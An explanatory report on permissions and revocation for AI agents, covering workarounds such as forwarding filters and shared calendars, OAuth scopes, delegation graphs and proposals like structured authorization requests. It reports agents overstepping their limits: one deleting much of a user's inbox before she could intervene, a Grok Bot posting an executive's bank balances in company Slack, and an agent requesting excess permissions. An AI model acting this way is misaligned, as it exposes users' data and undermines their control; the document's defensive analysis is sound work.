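At nine the queue delivers the message, and the booking agent confirms the class. Cancelling didn't prevent this because a cancellation in MCP is a request that may not take effect immediately. A2A, a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to each other, also guarantees only an attempt to cancel. Checking whether each service has finished isn't reliable either. Two services can both appear finished if one sends a message just after it is checked and the other is checked just before the message arrives.

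Zhu and Wang propose a two-stage shutdown. A central record first stops anyone from issuing new permissions under the old grant. Each service then adds a "fence", a check that refuses any later action relying on that grant. The system reports that access has ended only when every registered service has accounted for its remaining work. If a service doesn't answer, the result is "indeterminate", however long the user waits.

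In the tests, the system still carried out an already scheduled action in two runs that used only cancellation and in one that used only the central record. Adding the fence blocked the action in two runs. The tests involved no real providers, so they show that the method can work but not that a swimming pool would adopt it. The method can't confirm a shutdown at a service that offers no way to check, or undo anything a service has already done.

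Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to intervene while an agent is working and contest the result afterwards. Yue had to run to another room to intervene, and by then the agent had deleted much of her email.

### How does Maya switch off each workaround?

Maya's arrangements have no common off switch, but each part is fairly easy to end.

| Arrangement | How she ends it | What stops | What can remain |
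|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding filter | Deletes the filter | New copies of school mail | Every copy already forwarded |
| Shared calendar | Removes the agent from the sharing list | Reading and editing that calendar | Events the agent added, and anything it noted down |
| Invitations | Closes the agent's calendar account | New invitations and changes to old ones | Events she has accepted |
| Agent's own account | Closes it | Access to its mailbox and to anything shared with it | Messages it has sent, and copies kept elsewhere |
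| Password vault | Deletes the vault | Fetching passwords | Passwords the agent has already read, and websites it is still logged in to |

She can predict what each switch will do because she set up each part herself. If she deletes the filter, the school's mail stops reaching the agent, and the family calendar works as before. If she had connected her own account with one grant for mail and calendar, removing the app would end its access to both. To keep only the calendar, she would probably have to disconnect and reconnect the app, leaving mail unticked.

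Removing a calendar share also avoids the problem of unexpired tokens, because the calendar service checks both the token and the account's rights on every call. Once Maya takes the agent off the sharing list, its token no longer opens the family calendar, even if the token is still valid. She can check the list to confirm that the agent is gone, without knowing anything about tokens.

Maya's main difficulty is remembering everything she set up. The order in which she removes it can also matter, and she should delete the Gmail filter before she closes the agent's account. If she closes the account and forgets the filter, Gmail may keep trying to forward the school's mail. If the agent's email provider reuses old addresses, the next person to get the agent's address could then receive messages about Maya's daughter.

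Invitations need more care because the agent organises those events on its own calendar. Removing it from the family calendar doesn't affect them, so it could still move the parents' evening after Maya thinks she has ended its access. Before closing the agent's account, she should copy any events she wants to keep onto a calendar she owns. This includes the basketball schedule if the agent made a separate calendar for it, since Google deletes that calendar along with the account.

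Deleting a password vault is the least effective way to take access back, because the passwords that were in it still work. Brandon Gell's agent Zosia has the password to an Amazon account. If Gell removed the password from Zosia's folder, Zosia might still be logged in or have the password in its notes. Gell would need to change the password and sign out any open sessions.

Erasing a separate computer that a user bought for their agent may not end the agent's access. It removes the computer's copies of the tokens, but the grants stay on the user's online accounts until the user revokes them. If the agent saved a token somewhere else, that copy could still work.

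### What happens to the copies?

The forwarded school messages are in the agent's mailbox, where Maya can find and delete them. Other copies are harder to find. The agent may have written a summary in its memory, the software may keep a log of each tool call, and the company that runs the language model may have stored the conversation. Any of these may also be in a backup. Suppose the agent read the counsellor's letter and noted that Maya's daughter has an appointment every Thursday. Searching the agent's files for the school's address wouldn't find that note, and deleting the letter wouldn't remove it.

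In a survey of recent research, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that a stored result can outlast access to its source. Many agents are designed to keep information because it makes them more useful. SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) describes shared agents with "memories" that help them retain what they learn and get better at their job. Revoking a token makes a service refuse future requests, but it doesn't delete what the agent has already stored.

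Some products delete a user's data after the user revokes access. According to the newsletter Supercharged, when a user disconnects a bank account from ChatGPT's personal finance feature, ChatGPT permanently deletes the associated data within 30 days. Users can remove "financial memories" on the feature's own page, so a user who wants everything gone has to check the memories as well as disconnect the account.

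Maya's workarounds help here mainly because they limited what the agent could copy. In the earlier example, her school filter gave the agent 45 messages in its first month, whereas read access to her mailbox would have given it 25,200. She might be able to go through 45 messages to work out what information the agent has, but nobody would go through 25,200. If the agent disclosed any of the messages to someone else, deleting its own copies wouldn't undo that.

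### What if several agents share one connection?

Maya has only one agent. Someone with several may find that they all use the same connections, so cutting off one agent cuts off the others.

Shane Mac, a tech founder and investor, wrote on X in October that an AI agent had posted his personal bank balances in his company's Slack. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) describes screenshots of the conversation that followed. The agent, a Grok Bot made by Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), had posted a "monthly financial audit" in a channel for executives. The audit detailed Mac's spending on a home gym, including the septic tank drains. Mac wrote that the agent posted "as me", so the message appeared to come from him. When he complained, the agent apologised and said it would delete the message if it was still up.

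Reports differ on the cause of the leak. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, says it happened after agents "shared one cloud computer". InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a second-hand summary in Ukrainian, attributes it to confusion between chat names. Both could be true, because a mix-up over names would explain why the audit went to the executives, and the shared computer could explain how an agent working on Mac's personal finances was able to post in the company's Slack.

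Digital Matters' *What Is Grok Bot?* (2026) similarly describes a user's bots as sharing one cloud computer with a browser, files and a terminal. If one bot logs in to Slack in that browser, the others may be able to use the same login. Digital Matters also says the bots stop for approval before sending or publishing anything, which makes the incident harder to explain.

Consider a simplified version in which one agent reviews bank statements and another posts team updates.

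| | Shared connections | A separate grant for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finance agent can use | Bank and Slack | Bank |
| Team agent can use | Bank and Slack | Slack |
| If the user revokes Slack access | Both agents lose it | Only the team agent had it |
| If the user revokes bank access | Both agents lose it | Only the finance agent had it |

When agents share a connection, the user can't take Slack away from the finance agent without also taking it away from the team agent. The user could tell the finance agent not to use Slack, but the model might ignore that instruction. Separate grants for each agent fix this, but give the user more to manage. Four agents using five services need five grants if they share connections, and up to 20 if they don't.

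Separate accounts would also fix it, at least in Slack. If the team agent had its own Slack account and the finance agent had none, the finance agent couldn't use Slack unless it could get into the team agent's browser. The user could remove the team agent from one channel without affecting anything else. The team agent's messages would also appear under its own name, so colleagues reading a wrongly posted audit would at least know an agent had posted it.

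### Which agents lose access when one link is removed?

An agent can also pass its access to other agents. Suppose Maya now has a school agent and a travel agent, and both let a calendar agent use the family calendar. The calendar agent in turn uses a reminder agent.

```
        ┌──> School agent ──┐
Maya ───┤                   ├──> Calendar agent ──> Reminder agent
        └──> Travel agent ──┘
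```

If Maya removes the link between the school agent and the calendar agent, the calendar agent still has permission through the travel agent. A simple system might revoke everything that comes after the removed link, which would cut off the calendar agent and break her travel plans.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a more exact rule, which Zhou and Zhang include in their survey. An agent keeps its access as long as at least one unbroken route connects it to the user. If *G* is the graph and *R* is the set of links the user removes, then

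agents that lose access = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *R*)

where reach(*G*) means every agent that Maya's permission can reach by following the arrows, and the backslash means "except". A computer can work this out by tracing the graph twice, once with the links and once without them.

| Link removed | Loses access | Keeps access |
|---|---|---|
| School agent → calendar agent | Nobody | All four |
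| Maya → school agent | School agent | Travel, calendar and reminder agents |
| Calendar agent → reminder agent | Reminder agent | The other three |
| School agent → calendar agent, and travel agent → calendar agent | Calendar and reminder agents | School and travel agents |

Programmers could easily get the last row wrong. Removing either link alone cuts off nobody, so if a system works out each removal separately on the original graph and combines the results, it will also cut off nobody. It has to work out the effect of removing both links together.

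A system can also revoke too little. If the reminder agent belongs to another company, a revocation that follows only the first company's records would cut off the calendar agent but miss the reminder agent. Under the OAuth token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, revoking the original token doesn't necessarily cancel a token made from it, though the company running the server can add that feature.

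Liu and colleagues tested their rule on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent got its permission from more than one other agent, and in eight, the sharing crossed organisational boundaries. They ran each combination 20 times. Their rule preserved access in all 320 cases where a shared agent had another route to its permission, whereas the simple system would have cut it off. The repeated runs add little because they use the same 25 combinations, but the result shows that such sharing is more than a theoretical problem. It doesn't show how common sharing is among ordinary users' agents.

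The rule assumes that any one route is enough for the calendar agent to act. If Maya had required the school and travel agents to agree first, removing either link should stop it. If she no longer trusts the calendar agent itself, she needs to revoke that agent, because under this rule removing a single link leaves it running.

An agent that keeps its access may also have work it should no longer finish. If Maya removes the school agent, a job it gave the calendar agent may still be waiting to run. Zhu and Wang would let the calendar agent keep working for the travel agent, but not finish the school agent's job merely because it still has access. The system would have to stop that job or find separate authority for it.

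### Warning other services and letting access expire

When a server revokes a token, other services may not be notified. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets services that have been set up in advance send each other signed messages about events such as a session ending or a credential changing. If an administrator at Maya's workplace suspended an agent's account, the company's login system could send a message to the calendar service, which could then reject a token that would otherwise work for another 55 minutes.

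Both services have to support CAEP, and the one receiving the message decides what to do. Maya can't send a message from her personal account. CAEP's events mostly concern sessions, credentials and devices, and none of them means "the school agent may no longer use the calendar agent". Liu and colleagues leave it to other systems to deliver revocations. CAEP could perhaps carry them if someone defined a suitable event, although a message wouldn't delete any copies.

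Access that expires will end even if a message revoking it never reaches the agent. Zhu and Wang mention credentials that expire quickly unless the software controlling the agent keeps renewing them. If they last five minutes, an agent that loses contact has at most five minutes of access left. At one email a second, it could delete 300 emails in that time instead of 3,300. But a brief network failure could also interrupt a task the user still wants.

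Users might prefer access to end when the task does, but someone has to decide when that is. In the earlier example from Chen and colleagues, Alice asks her agent on Monday to plan a picnic for Saturday. If its access ends when it books the park, it can't change the booking when the forecast turns bad. If its access lasts until Saturday, it spends days holding permissions it may never use. An agent may also be wrong that it has finished. Polly had entered a whole basketball schedule before Vo noticed that every game was on the wrong day, and it would have needed calendar access again to correct them.

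Maya's filter and calendar share don't expire, so the best she can do is set herself a reminder to remove them. Google's seven-day limit on test projects automatically ends a home-made agent's access, but Poncardas treats it as a nuisance to get around.

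## When does a workaround show that a permission feature is missing?

Maya forwards the school's email because Gmail has no permission limited to one sender, but a workaround doesn't always mean that a feature is missing. Someone else could set up the same forwarding rule for a different reason, and adding the permission might then change nothing.

### Five reasons for the same forwarding rule

Suppose five people each forward a school's email to an agent. Maya does it because no setting gives her the limit she wants. Ben's email provider hasn't adopted an existing standard that would let it offer the limit. Carla's provider offers the limit, but she never found the setting, or her agent requested broader access. Dev knows about the setting, but using it would take more money or effort than a forwarding rule. Elena wouldn't connect an agent to her mailbox whatever the settings were.

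Their five filters look identical, so telling the reasons apart takes some other observation.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The feature doesn't exist | No combination of settings gives the limit, and users drop the workaround once a service adds it |
| A standard exists, but the service hasn't adopted it | People with the same need don't build the workaround on services that have adopted it |
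| The user or agent didn't find the feature | Users switch as soon as somebody shows them the setting |
| The feature costs too much | Users or developers know about it, and switch when it becomes cheaper or easier |
| The user distrusts the agent | The user keeps the workaround even when the feature is free and familiar |

One person can have several reasons for limiting an agent's access. In Vo's trial, the read-only calendar permission already existed, but Polly had requested too much access. Vo uninstalled the agent even after getting the narrower permission, which looks more like distrust. That distrust didn't last, since she was running nine agents by the end of March.

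Google forbids developers to request permissions they don't need, including permissions that only later features would use. Polly's first request plainly went beyond a calendar task, but Google probably wouldn't have caught it. Google's *Restricted scope verification* exempts apps used only by the developer and a few people they know, so someone who registers a home-made agent has to review its permission requests themselves.

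A protection can also exist but be switched off. One Reddit user quoted by Ma and colleagues listed several protections that OpenClaw users had to set up themselves, including a sandbox and a list of tools the agent may not use. Someone who didn't know about them might buy a separate computer instead, and an observer might wrongly conclude from the purchase that OpenClaw had no such controls.

### What password sharing showed before OAuth

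Password sharing is the best precedent for treating a workaround as a sign that a feature is missing. Hardt lists five problems with sharing passwords, and OAuth addressed some more fully than others.

| Problem with sharing a password | What OAuth changed | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Applications store the password, typically in plain text | The application stores a token instead | The application still has to protect the token |
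| Services must support passwords, despite their weaknesses | Applications no longer need the password | People may still sign in with one |
| Applications get overly broad access, with no limit on what or for how long | Tokens have scopes and lifetimes | The service decides how narrow the scopes are |
| Users can't shut out one application without shutting out all of them | Each application has its own token | Agents that share a connection bring the problem back |
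| A break-in at one application exposes the password and everything behind it | A stolen token exposes only what it covers | A token for a whole mailbox still exposes the whole mailbox |

The third row matters most for Maya. OAuth lets each service define its own scopes, so Gmail could offer one for "mail from the school", but it doesn't. The limit comes from the permissions Gmail chose to offer, and a new version of OAuth wouldn't remove it by itself.

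The precedent is also limited as evidence of what users want from a permission system. A user who gave a printing service her password showed that she wanted her photos printed, but she may never have thought about scopes, expiry dates or separate credentials. Engineers worked out those requirements by studying what was wrong with the workaround. Similarly, Maya's forwarding rule is good evidence that she wants help with school email, but weaker evidence of how Gmail should provide it.

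Hardt's OAuth 2.0 standard did not get rid of passwords completely. It still let highly trusted applications collect the user's password once and exchange it for a token if no other method was available. A new permission feature can therefore still support the old workaround for a while.

### How researchers traced hospital workarounds to their causes

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) shows how much work it can take to find out why people bypass a safety feature. In the hospitals studied, nurses were supposed to scan a patient's wristband and the barcode on each medicine. The software then warned the nurse if the patient, drug, dose, route or time was wrong.

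The researchers studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006, using five methods:

- They carried out 62 structured observations and shadowed 31 nurses at two of the hospitals.
- They interviewed 29 nurses, along with pharmacists, managers and technical staff.
- They sat in on staff meetings about the barcode system.
- They took part in one hospital's exercise to map what could go wrong when staff give medicines. It identified 202 possible failures, 92 of them related to the barcode system.
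- They analysed a month of records from four hospitals, showing when nurses had overridden the system and what reason they gave.

A study of barcode scanning in hospitals found 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' wristband barcodes on doorjambs or clipboards, or wore them on belt rings, so that they could scan a patient without going to the bed. Patients chewed and soaked their wristbands, computer carts didn't fit through doors, and nurses were reluctant to wake people up to scan them. Some medicine barcodes were unreadable because labels reminding staff to scan them covered them up. A manager who saw only the belt ring might have missed these causes and blamed the nurse.

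Nurses overrode the system for 31,772 of 307,698 recorded doses of medicine (10.3%) and 6,035 of 142,203 patient checks (4.2%). For 24,620 of the medicine overrides, the recorded reason amounted to "it wouldn't scan", which doesn't distinguish a bad barcode from a bad scanner. For patient checks, 3,631 overrides involved a missing or unreadable wristband and 1,334 involved equipment trouble such as a dead battery, both of which a hospital could act on.

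Causes and workarounds also didn't match one to one. Koppel and colleagues linked giving medicine without scanning it to 19 of the 31 causes, and a slow or difficult scanning procedure contributed to 14 of the 15 workarounds. Fixing one cause might make several workarounds less common without ending any of them. Even with the workarounds, the system apparently led nurses to change what they were about to do after 23,828 warnings in one year at four of the hospitals.

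The nurses in this study knew somebody was watching them, and the researchers didn't measure harm to patients and couldn't say which causes produced the most errors. A later study of four Dutch hospitals, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, used disguised observation to make nurses less likely to change their behavior, and tested possible causes statistically.

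There seems to be no comparable study of email agents. Researchers would need to watch people set up an agent, ask those who opened a second account why they did, and compare their answers with the permissions the agent had requested. Providers' consent records could show which permissions users unchecked, but like the hospital records, they would be better at showing what people did than why.

### Theories of workarounds and of users as inventors

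Some definitions assume that a workaround points to a fault. One from 1988 describes workarounds as procedures that people devise "to compensate for system deficiencies". Alter (2014), in *Theory of Workarounds*, objects that workarounds may or may not compensate for deficiencies. Alter defines a workaround more broadly, as a change people make to part of a work system to get past something they think is keeping them from a goal. The cause may be an obstacle or a difference in what people want.

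Alter's example of conflicting goals is a hotel chain that deliberately restricted its employees' internet use. Staff who needed to email customers got around the restriction by secretly using the faster guest network. Similarly, if Maya's employer turned off automatic forwarding and she forwarded work email to her agent by hand, her workaround would show that she disagreed with her employer, not that a feature was missing.

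The research also has a problem with circular reasoning. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, found that researchers have used the word for different things, which casts doubt on some of those researchers' theoretical conclusions. In *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier research, the reviewers sometimes had to consider a behaviour's suggested cause to decide whether it was a workaround, so they could hardly use the behaviour as independent evidence of that cause. Agent mailboxes raise the same difficulty, since some users may want them only for sign-ups, not to limit the agent's access.

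Research on innovation gives a more optimistic reason to study these users. An essay from BBVA OpenMind argues that users are the first to develop many, and perhaps most, new products. Rotterdam School of Management describes "lead users", a rare group whose needs are well ahead of a trend and who tend to build their own solutions. Vo and Hansson fit this description fairly well, since they were trying agents months before most people and their employers' rules didn't force them to use workarounds. *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms* describes how workarounds can also change official systems, either by becoming accepted practice or by leading an organisation to redesign the software that caused them.

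In *Users as innovators*, Trott, Van Der Duin and Hartmann (2013) are more sceptical, concluding that lead users can contribute but that their contribution shouldn't be overstated. They cite earlier researchers who found that users hadn't developed the most radical innovations of the previous 35 years. A designer might therefore listen to users about the need but be more careful about copying their solution. Forwarding email, for example, leaves copies in a second mailbox, which an official feature wouldn't have to do.

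### How the cost of Google's review encourages forwarding

Some people who would happily connect their account to an agent forward mail to it instead, because the agent's developer wants to avoid Google's review.

An app that reads Gmail for the general public needs a restricted scope, which Google must review. Google expects this review to take six weeks, compared with ten business days for scopes in the less strict "sensitive" tier. If the app can access users' data from or through a server, as most hosted agents can, the developer must also pay for an outside security assessment at least once a year.

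The assessment has become much cheaper. When it was new, TechSpot reported a price of $15,000 to $75,000 or more. The Register (2019) quoted the maker of Leave Me Alone, an app that used Gmail's restricted scopes, who thought his firm might have to abandon its Gmail users. In *Casa verification* (D'Mello, 2024), a discussion among developers, one participant said the usual level cost $540 a year, after Google had withdrawn a free self-assessment. According to inbox.dog's *Passing Google's CASA Tier 2 Audit for Gmail OAuth*, a small developer paid about the same and needed two to three weeks for the whole process. Temple (2026), in *CASA Assessment*, expected to pay at least $675 for each of two apps.

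Even these prices can matter to a small product. At $675 a year, the cost per customer is $13.50 with 50 customers, but only 13.5 cents with 5,000. D'Mello closed some Drive apps because about $500 a year was no longer worth paying. Other developers may give up because of outdated prices. In March, a forum user called loknload (2026) had read that assessments typically cost more than $10,000, and thought this ruled out a small Gmail app.

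Forwarding avoids the review because the app never gets a Gmail token, and Nylas advertises this as an advantage. The review can also encourage developers to look for less restricted scopes that would do the same job, which is presumably what Google wants. The one developer who answered Temple suggested doing this.

The cost of Google's security assessment explains email forwarding better than it explains calendar sharing. According to Nango's guide to Google's reviews, most Calendar scopes need Google's verification but not the security assessment. A small agent company might therefore connect directly to its customers' calendars but ask them to forward their email. An outsider could mistake this for evidence that the customers trusted the agent more with their calendars than with their email.

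Vo's agent was for personal use and therefore exempt from the review, so cost doesn't explain why she forwarded a message to Polly. One way to separate the two motives is to look at what people forward. A developer avoiding the review has no particular reason to want less mail and may ask for all of it, whereas a cautious user will try to send only a few messages.

A narrower Gmail scope might not solve the developer's problem. Google treats any Gmail scope that allows access to message bodies as restricted, so under the current policy a scope limited to one label would still need the review. Google would have to make an exception, as it already does in Drive for files that users share one at a time.

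### What the test suggests about each need

A user may open a separate account to keep the agent out of their own, or to show other people who is acting. Showing who is acting is mostly a problem of adoption, because services support OAuth's token exchange unevenly. Vo opened Polly's account for the first reason. She wanted the agent to start with no access, which a new account already provides. She opened it before she saw any consent screen, so a badly designed list of scopes can't have prompted her.

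Forwarding selected messages to an agent is the strongest evidence of a missing permission feature, because no Gmail setting lets a connected agent read only the school's mail as it arrives. The case for a new permission would be weaker if people who could share a single Outlook folder still forwarded their email.

Whether a calendar workaround shows that a permission feature is missing depends on what the user wants. If the agent needs only read-only access or busy times, the narrower permission already exists, and the problem is that the app asks for more. If the user wants to limit the agent to one existing calendar, the feature is missing for apps, because Google lets users share a single calendar with another account but doesn't let them restrict an app to one.

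Calendar invitations already cover proposals for single events, but there is no way to approve a whole season of basketball games before they appear on a shared calendar. Gmail also lacks a permission that covers only drafts.

Users can already remove one agent if it has its own grant. Where several agents share a connection, as Shane Mac's may have done, the service might support separate grants that the agent product doesn't use. There is also less evidence that users build workarounds to make agents easy to remove. Vo wanted to limit what her agent could do, and Hansson mainly wanted to see how his would manage, so easy removal was more of a side benefit.

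| Need | Most likely explanation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent out of the user's own account | Distrust; an ordinary second account already meets the need | Moderate: Vo did this before seeing any scopes |
| Show both the user and the agent | A standard exists, but few services use it fully | Good on the standard, weak on how many users want this |
| Let the agent read selected messages | Missing in Gmail; for some hosted products, the cost of review | Good |
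| Limit the agent to reading a calendar | The permission exists, but the agent or app asks for more | Good: Vo got it by complaining |
| Give rights over one existing calendar | Missing for apps, although accounts have it | Good |
| Let the agent propose one event | Invitations already do this | Good |
| Let the agent write drafts but not send them | Missing in Gmail | Good on the gap, weak on demand |
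| Remove one agent of several | The feature exists, but the product may share connections | Weak: one incident, with conflicting reports |

### Whose workarounds get noticed

The people who describe workarounds are not typical. Alter points out that a workaround requires someone who can imagine it and carry it out. Vo could question a list of scopes because she knew what the entries meant. Someone with the same worry but less technical knowledge might connect everything or give up on agents. Neither choice would look like demand for a narrower permission.

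These groups also leave different traces. People who connect their accounts appear in the provider's records but may never write about it. People who decide against using an agent often leave no record. People who spend an evening building an elaborate workaround have more reason to write about it.

Imagine 1,000 people who consider using an email agent. These numbers are invented:

| Choice | People | Posts they write |
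|---|---|---|
| Connect their own account | 600 | 6 |
| Decide not to use an agent | 360 | 2 |
| Build a workaround | 40 | 10 |

More than half of the 18 posts describe workarounds, although only 4% of the people built one. A bigger sample wouldn't correct this, because ten times as many people behaving the same way would produce 180 posts with the same misleading proportion.

The bias probably affects the five explanations unequally. Technical users are better at finding settings, so their accounts may understate how often other people miss them. They also tend to run their own agents, so their accounts don't show the cost of Google's review, which falls on companies that sell to the public. Ma and colleagues noticed a similar bias in posts about who can use OpenClaw at all, where the reports of useful work came from people who had already got through the set-up.

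Distrust may be the hardest to measure, since the most distrustful people never install an agent. Asking them which limits would change their minds might help, but people can easily overestimate their own caution, as Summer Yue's move to her real inbox suggests.

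## How would proposed authorization designs handle the same tasks?

Suppose Maya has booked flights for a family trip and wants her agent to help plan around them. For two weeks from 7 December, the agent may read one airline's confirmations, check busy times on her work calendar and propose events on the family calendar. It may not send mail as her or pass on its access.

Maya's workarounds cover most of this. A filter can forward the airline's mail to the agent's account, her work account can share only busy times, and the agent can send her invitations. But the invitations go to her primary calendar instead of the family one. Neither the filter nor the calendar sharing expires, and the agent could give its password to another agent. Several proposed designs would let her state these limits directly.

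### The task as a structured OAuth request

An ordinary OAuth request lists scopes by name, which works for "read mail" but not for "read this airline's mail until 21 December". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds an `authorization_details` field, which holds a list of structured objects. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, published this as a standard, RFC 9396, in 2023.

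If one provider hosted Maya's mailbox and both calendars, the agent's software could put this in the new field:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "https://provider.example/mail",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "sender_domain": "airline.example",
    "expires": "2026-12-21T09:00:00Z",
    "onward_delegation": false
  },
  {
    "type": "https://provider.example/calendar",
    "actions": ["read_busy_times"],
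    "identifier": "maya-work",
    "expires": "2026-12-21T09:00:00Z",
    "onward_delegation": false
  },
  {
    "type": "https://provider.example/calendar",
    "actions": ["propose_event"],
    "identifier": "maya-family",
    "expires": "2026-12-21T09:00:00Z",
    "onward_delegation": false
  }
]
```

The standard defines only some of these fields, and the provider has to supply the rest.

| Field | What the standard defines | What the provider must decide |
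|---|---|---|
| `type` | Every object needs one | Which types exist and what each may contain |
| `actions` | A common field for kinds of action | What "propose_event" does |
| `identifier` | A common field for one resource | Which calendar "maya-family" is |
| `sender_domain` | Nothing | Which senders match |
| `expires` | Nothing | When access ends, and which service checks |
| `onward_delegation` | Nothing | What counts as passing access on |

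No object mentions sending mail, so approving the request wouldn't let the agent send any. But the first object covers all old messages from the airline, which a forwarding filter would leave out. Maya could add a start date if the provider had defined a field for one.

The two calendars need separate objects because every action listed in an object applies to every calendar listed in it. If a developer put both calendars and both actions in one object, the agent would get four permissions, including one to propose events on Maya's work calendar. With separate objects, Maya grants only the two permissions she wants.

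The standard could also give Maya more control over the request. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe an app that requests bank account information without naming an account. The user selects the accounts while giving consent, and the server adds them to the grant. Maya could select the family calendar in the same way, and the server could let her set the end date.

For this to work, the provider has to define the types, decide how to show them on the consent screen, and make its mail and calendar services check the details. The standard requires a server to refuse any type or field it doesn't recognise. This protects the user, since a server that ignored `sender_domain` would give the agent the whole mailbox. A developer could still undo the limit by also requesting an ordinary scope for reading all mail. The standard allows both in one request so that services can switch over gradually,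 but each service decides how to combine them.

The ban on passing access to other agents is the hardest part to enforce. The provider could refuse to issue tokens to other agents, but it might not notice if Maya's agent gave away its own. Chen and colleagues point to DPoP, an OAuth extension that ties a token to a key held by one piece of software, so that a copied token is useless without the key. Even with DPoP, Maya's agent could read a confirmation and send the text to another agent. Zhou and Zhang treat reading a document and transmitting it as separate permissions. They count even processing a document with a hosted service as disclosing it to that service.

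### Proving whom the agent works for

A structured request describes what an agent may do, but the service receiving it also needs to know whose agent it is. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked credentials. Maya would sign in to an identity provider, such as the company whose account she uses to log in elsewhere, register her agent there, and then sign a delegation token for the agent.

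| Credential | What it lets a service check |
|---|---|
| User's ID token | Which person the identity provider signed in |
| Agent-ID token | Which agent this is, and any recorded details of its abilities and limits |
| Delegation token | That this person authorised this agent, within stated limits and until a stated time |

The delegation token refers to the other two tokens, so another agent couldn't simply attach it to its own identity. Token exchange can also produce a token that names both parties, but the authorization server issues that token, while Maya signs the delegation token herself. Her token could include the two-week limit and an address where services can check whether she has revoked it.

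The agent-ID token could prevent a different kind of mistake. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, but the portal treats it as able to use everything in the patient's record, including a video assessment. The doctor then relies on a diagnosis made without the video. If the agent's credential had recorded this limit, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

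None of the three credentials makes a service enforce the limits in the delegation token. They also create a privacy risk, because the identity provider may be able to see which services Maya's agent visits. South and colleagues discuss credentials that an agent could present without involving a central provider each time, but these would need more work to match the existing systems for renewing and revoking access.

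### Turning a sentence into rules

Maya won't want to write JSON. South and colleagues suggest letting users describe the limits in ordinary language. A language model then translates the description into rules, which the user reviews before they take effect. In their example, a user lets an agent read and write files about one project but not the financial folders. The model works out which folders this covers, and the user corrects the list if necessary.

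For Maya's task, the draft might look like this:

| What Maya writes | Draft rule | What she might miss |
|---|---|---|
| "Read my airline confirmations" | Read mail from airline.example | Includes adverts and login codes, but not bookings made through a travel site |
| "See when I'm busy at work" | Read busy times on maya-work | Nothing obvious |
| "Suggest events for the family" | Propose events on maya-family | Her husband may get a notification before she has decided |
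| "Don't email anyone as me" | No permission to send from her account | The agent can still send from its own account |
| "Don't share your access" | No onward delegation | The agent may still share what it has read |
| "For two weeks" | Expires on 21 December | The flights may change after that |

The first row has the same mistake as Maya's forwarding filter. "Confirmation" describes what a message is about, but the rule tests only who sent it. A review screen could list the old messages the rule would catch, as Gmail's filter form does, and Maya would probably find 30 matching emails easier to check than the rule.

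South and colleagues separate limits on tasks, such as "plan the trip", from limits on resources, such as "this calendar". They recommend enforcing the resource limits with ordinary software and treating the rest of the instructions as guidance for the model. The mail service would then refuse a request for Maya's bank statements even if a malicious email had fooled the model.

They also allow for cases the rules don't cover. If a hotel confirmation arrived, the system could ask Maya whether the agent may read it. She would set fewer rules in advance but answer more questions, and people who get many such requests tend to approve them without reading them.

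### Why may this agent use this resource?

A server normally fixes an agent's permissions when it issues the agent's token. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) instead proposes a system that keeps a graph of the relations between people, agents and resources, and checks it on every request. The system approves a request only if it finds relations in the graph that explain why this agent may take this action on this resource for this user.

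Their June paper uses OpenFGA, open-source software based on Google's own authorization system. In its terms, these relations would let Maya's agent read the airline's mail:

```
Delegation   maya           delegatee   travel-agent   (until 21 December)
Scope        session-1      actor       travel-agent
             trip           holder      session-1
Resource     airline-mail   in_scope    trip
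             airline-mail   viewer      maya
```

Maya has delegated to the travel agent until 21 December. The agent is running in session 1. Both the session and the folder of airline mail belong to the trip, and Maya may view the folder. Ibrahim and Li call the trip a "scope", meaning an area of work rather than a permission in an OAuth grant.

An agent may view the folder only if it passes two tests:

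agents that may view it = (agents with an active session in its scope) ∩ (agents delegated by someone who may view it)

The calendars take more care because the delegation relation in the published schema names an agent but no particular action. Maya can read the details of her work calendar and edit the family one, so if the provider made those permissions available to agents, her agent could inherit both. One solution is for the provider to make her work busy times a separate resource from the work calendar, and to do the same with a list of proposals for the family calendar. The trip would then contain three resources: the airline mail, the busy times and the proposals.

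| What the agent tries to do | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read a flight confirmation | Allowed | Maya may view it, and it belongs to the trip |
| Check Maya's busy times at work | Allowed | The same |
| Propose "Leave for the airport" | Allowed | Maya may add proposals, and the list belongs to the trip |
| Read her bank statement | Refused | It doesn't belong to the trip |
| Send mail as Maya | Refused | Sending isn't part of the trip |
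| Read a confirmation on 22 December | Refused | The delegation has expired |
| Have a hotel agent read the confirmation | Refused | Maya doesn't allow onward delegation |

The last row needs an extra setting because the core model lets agents delegate to other agents. Ibrahim and Li describe a limit on how many times this can happen, and a limit of zero would prevent it, but they leave the details out of the core model. They also describe delegation that requires several people's approval, which might suit a calendar Maya shares with her husband.

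The model doesn't select the airline's mail. Maya still needs a filter to put those messages in a folder first, and the filter can make mistakes. Every service also has to check requests against the graph. If her employer's calendar doesn't, the graph's relations have no effect there.

Ibrahim and Li prove that if a service's existing rules meet certain conditions, adding agents under their model doesn't change what people can access. They also prove that, under the same conditions, an agent gets a permission only if there is an active session in the right scope and a valid delegation from someone who has that permission. The proofs can't show that someone entered the right relations.

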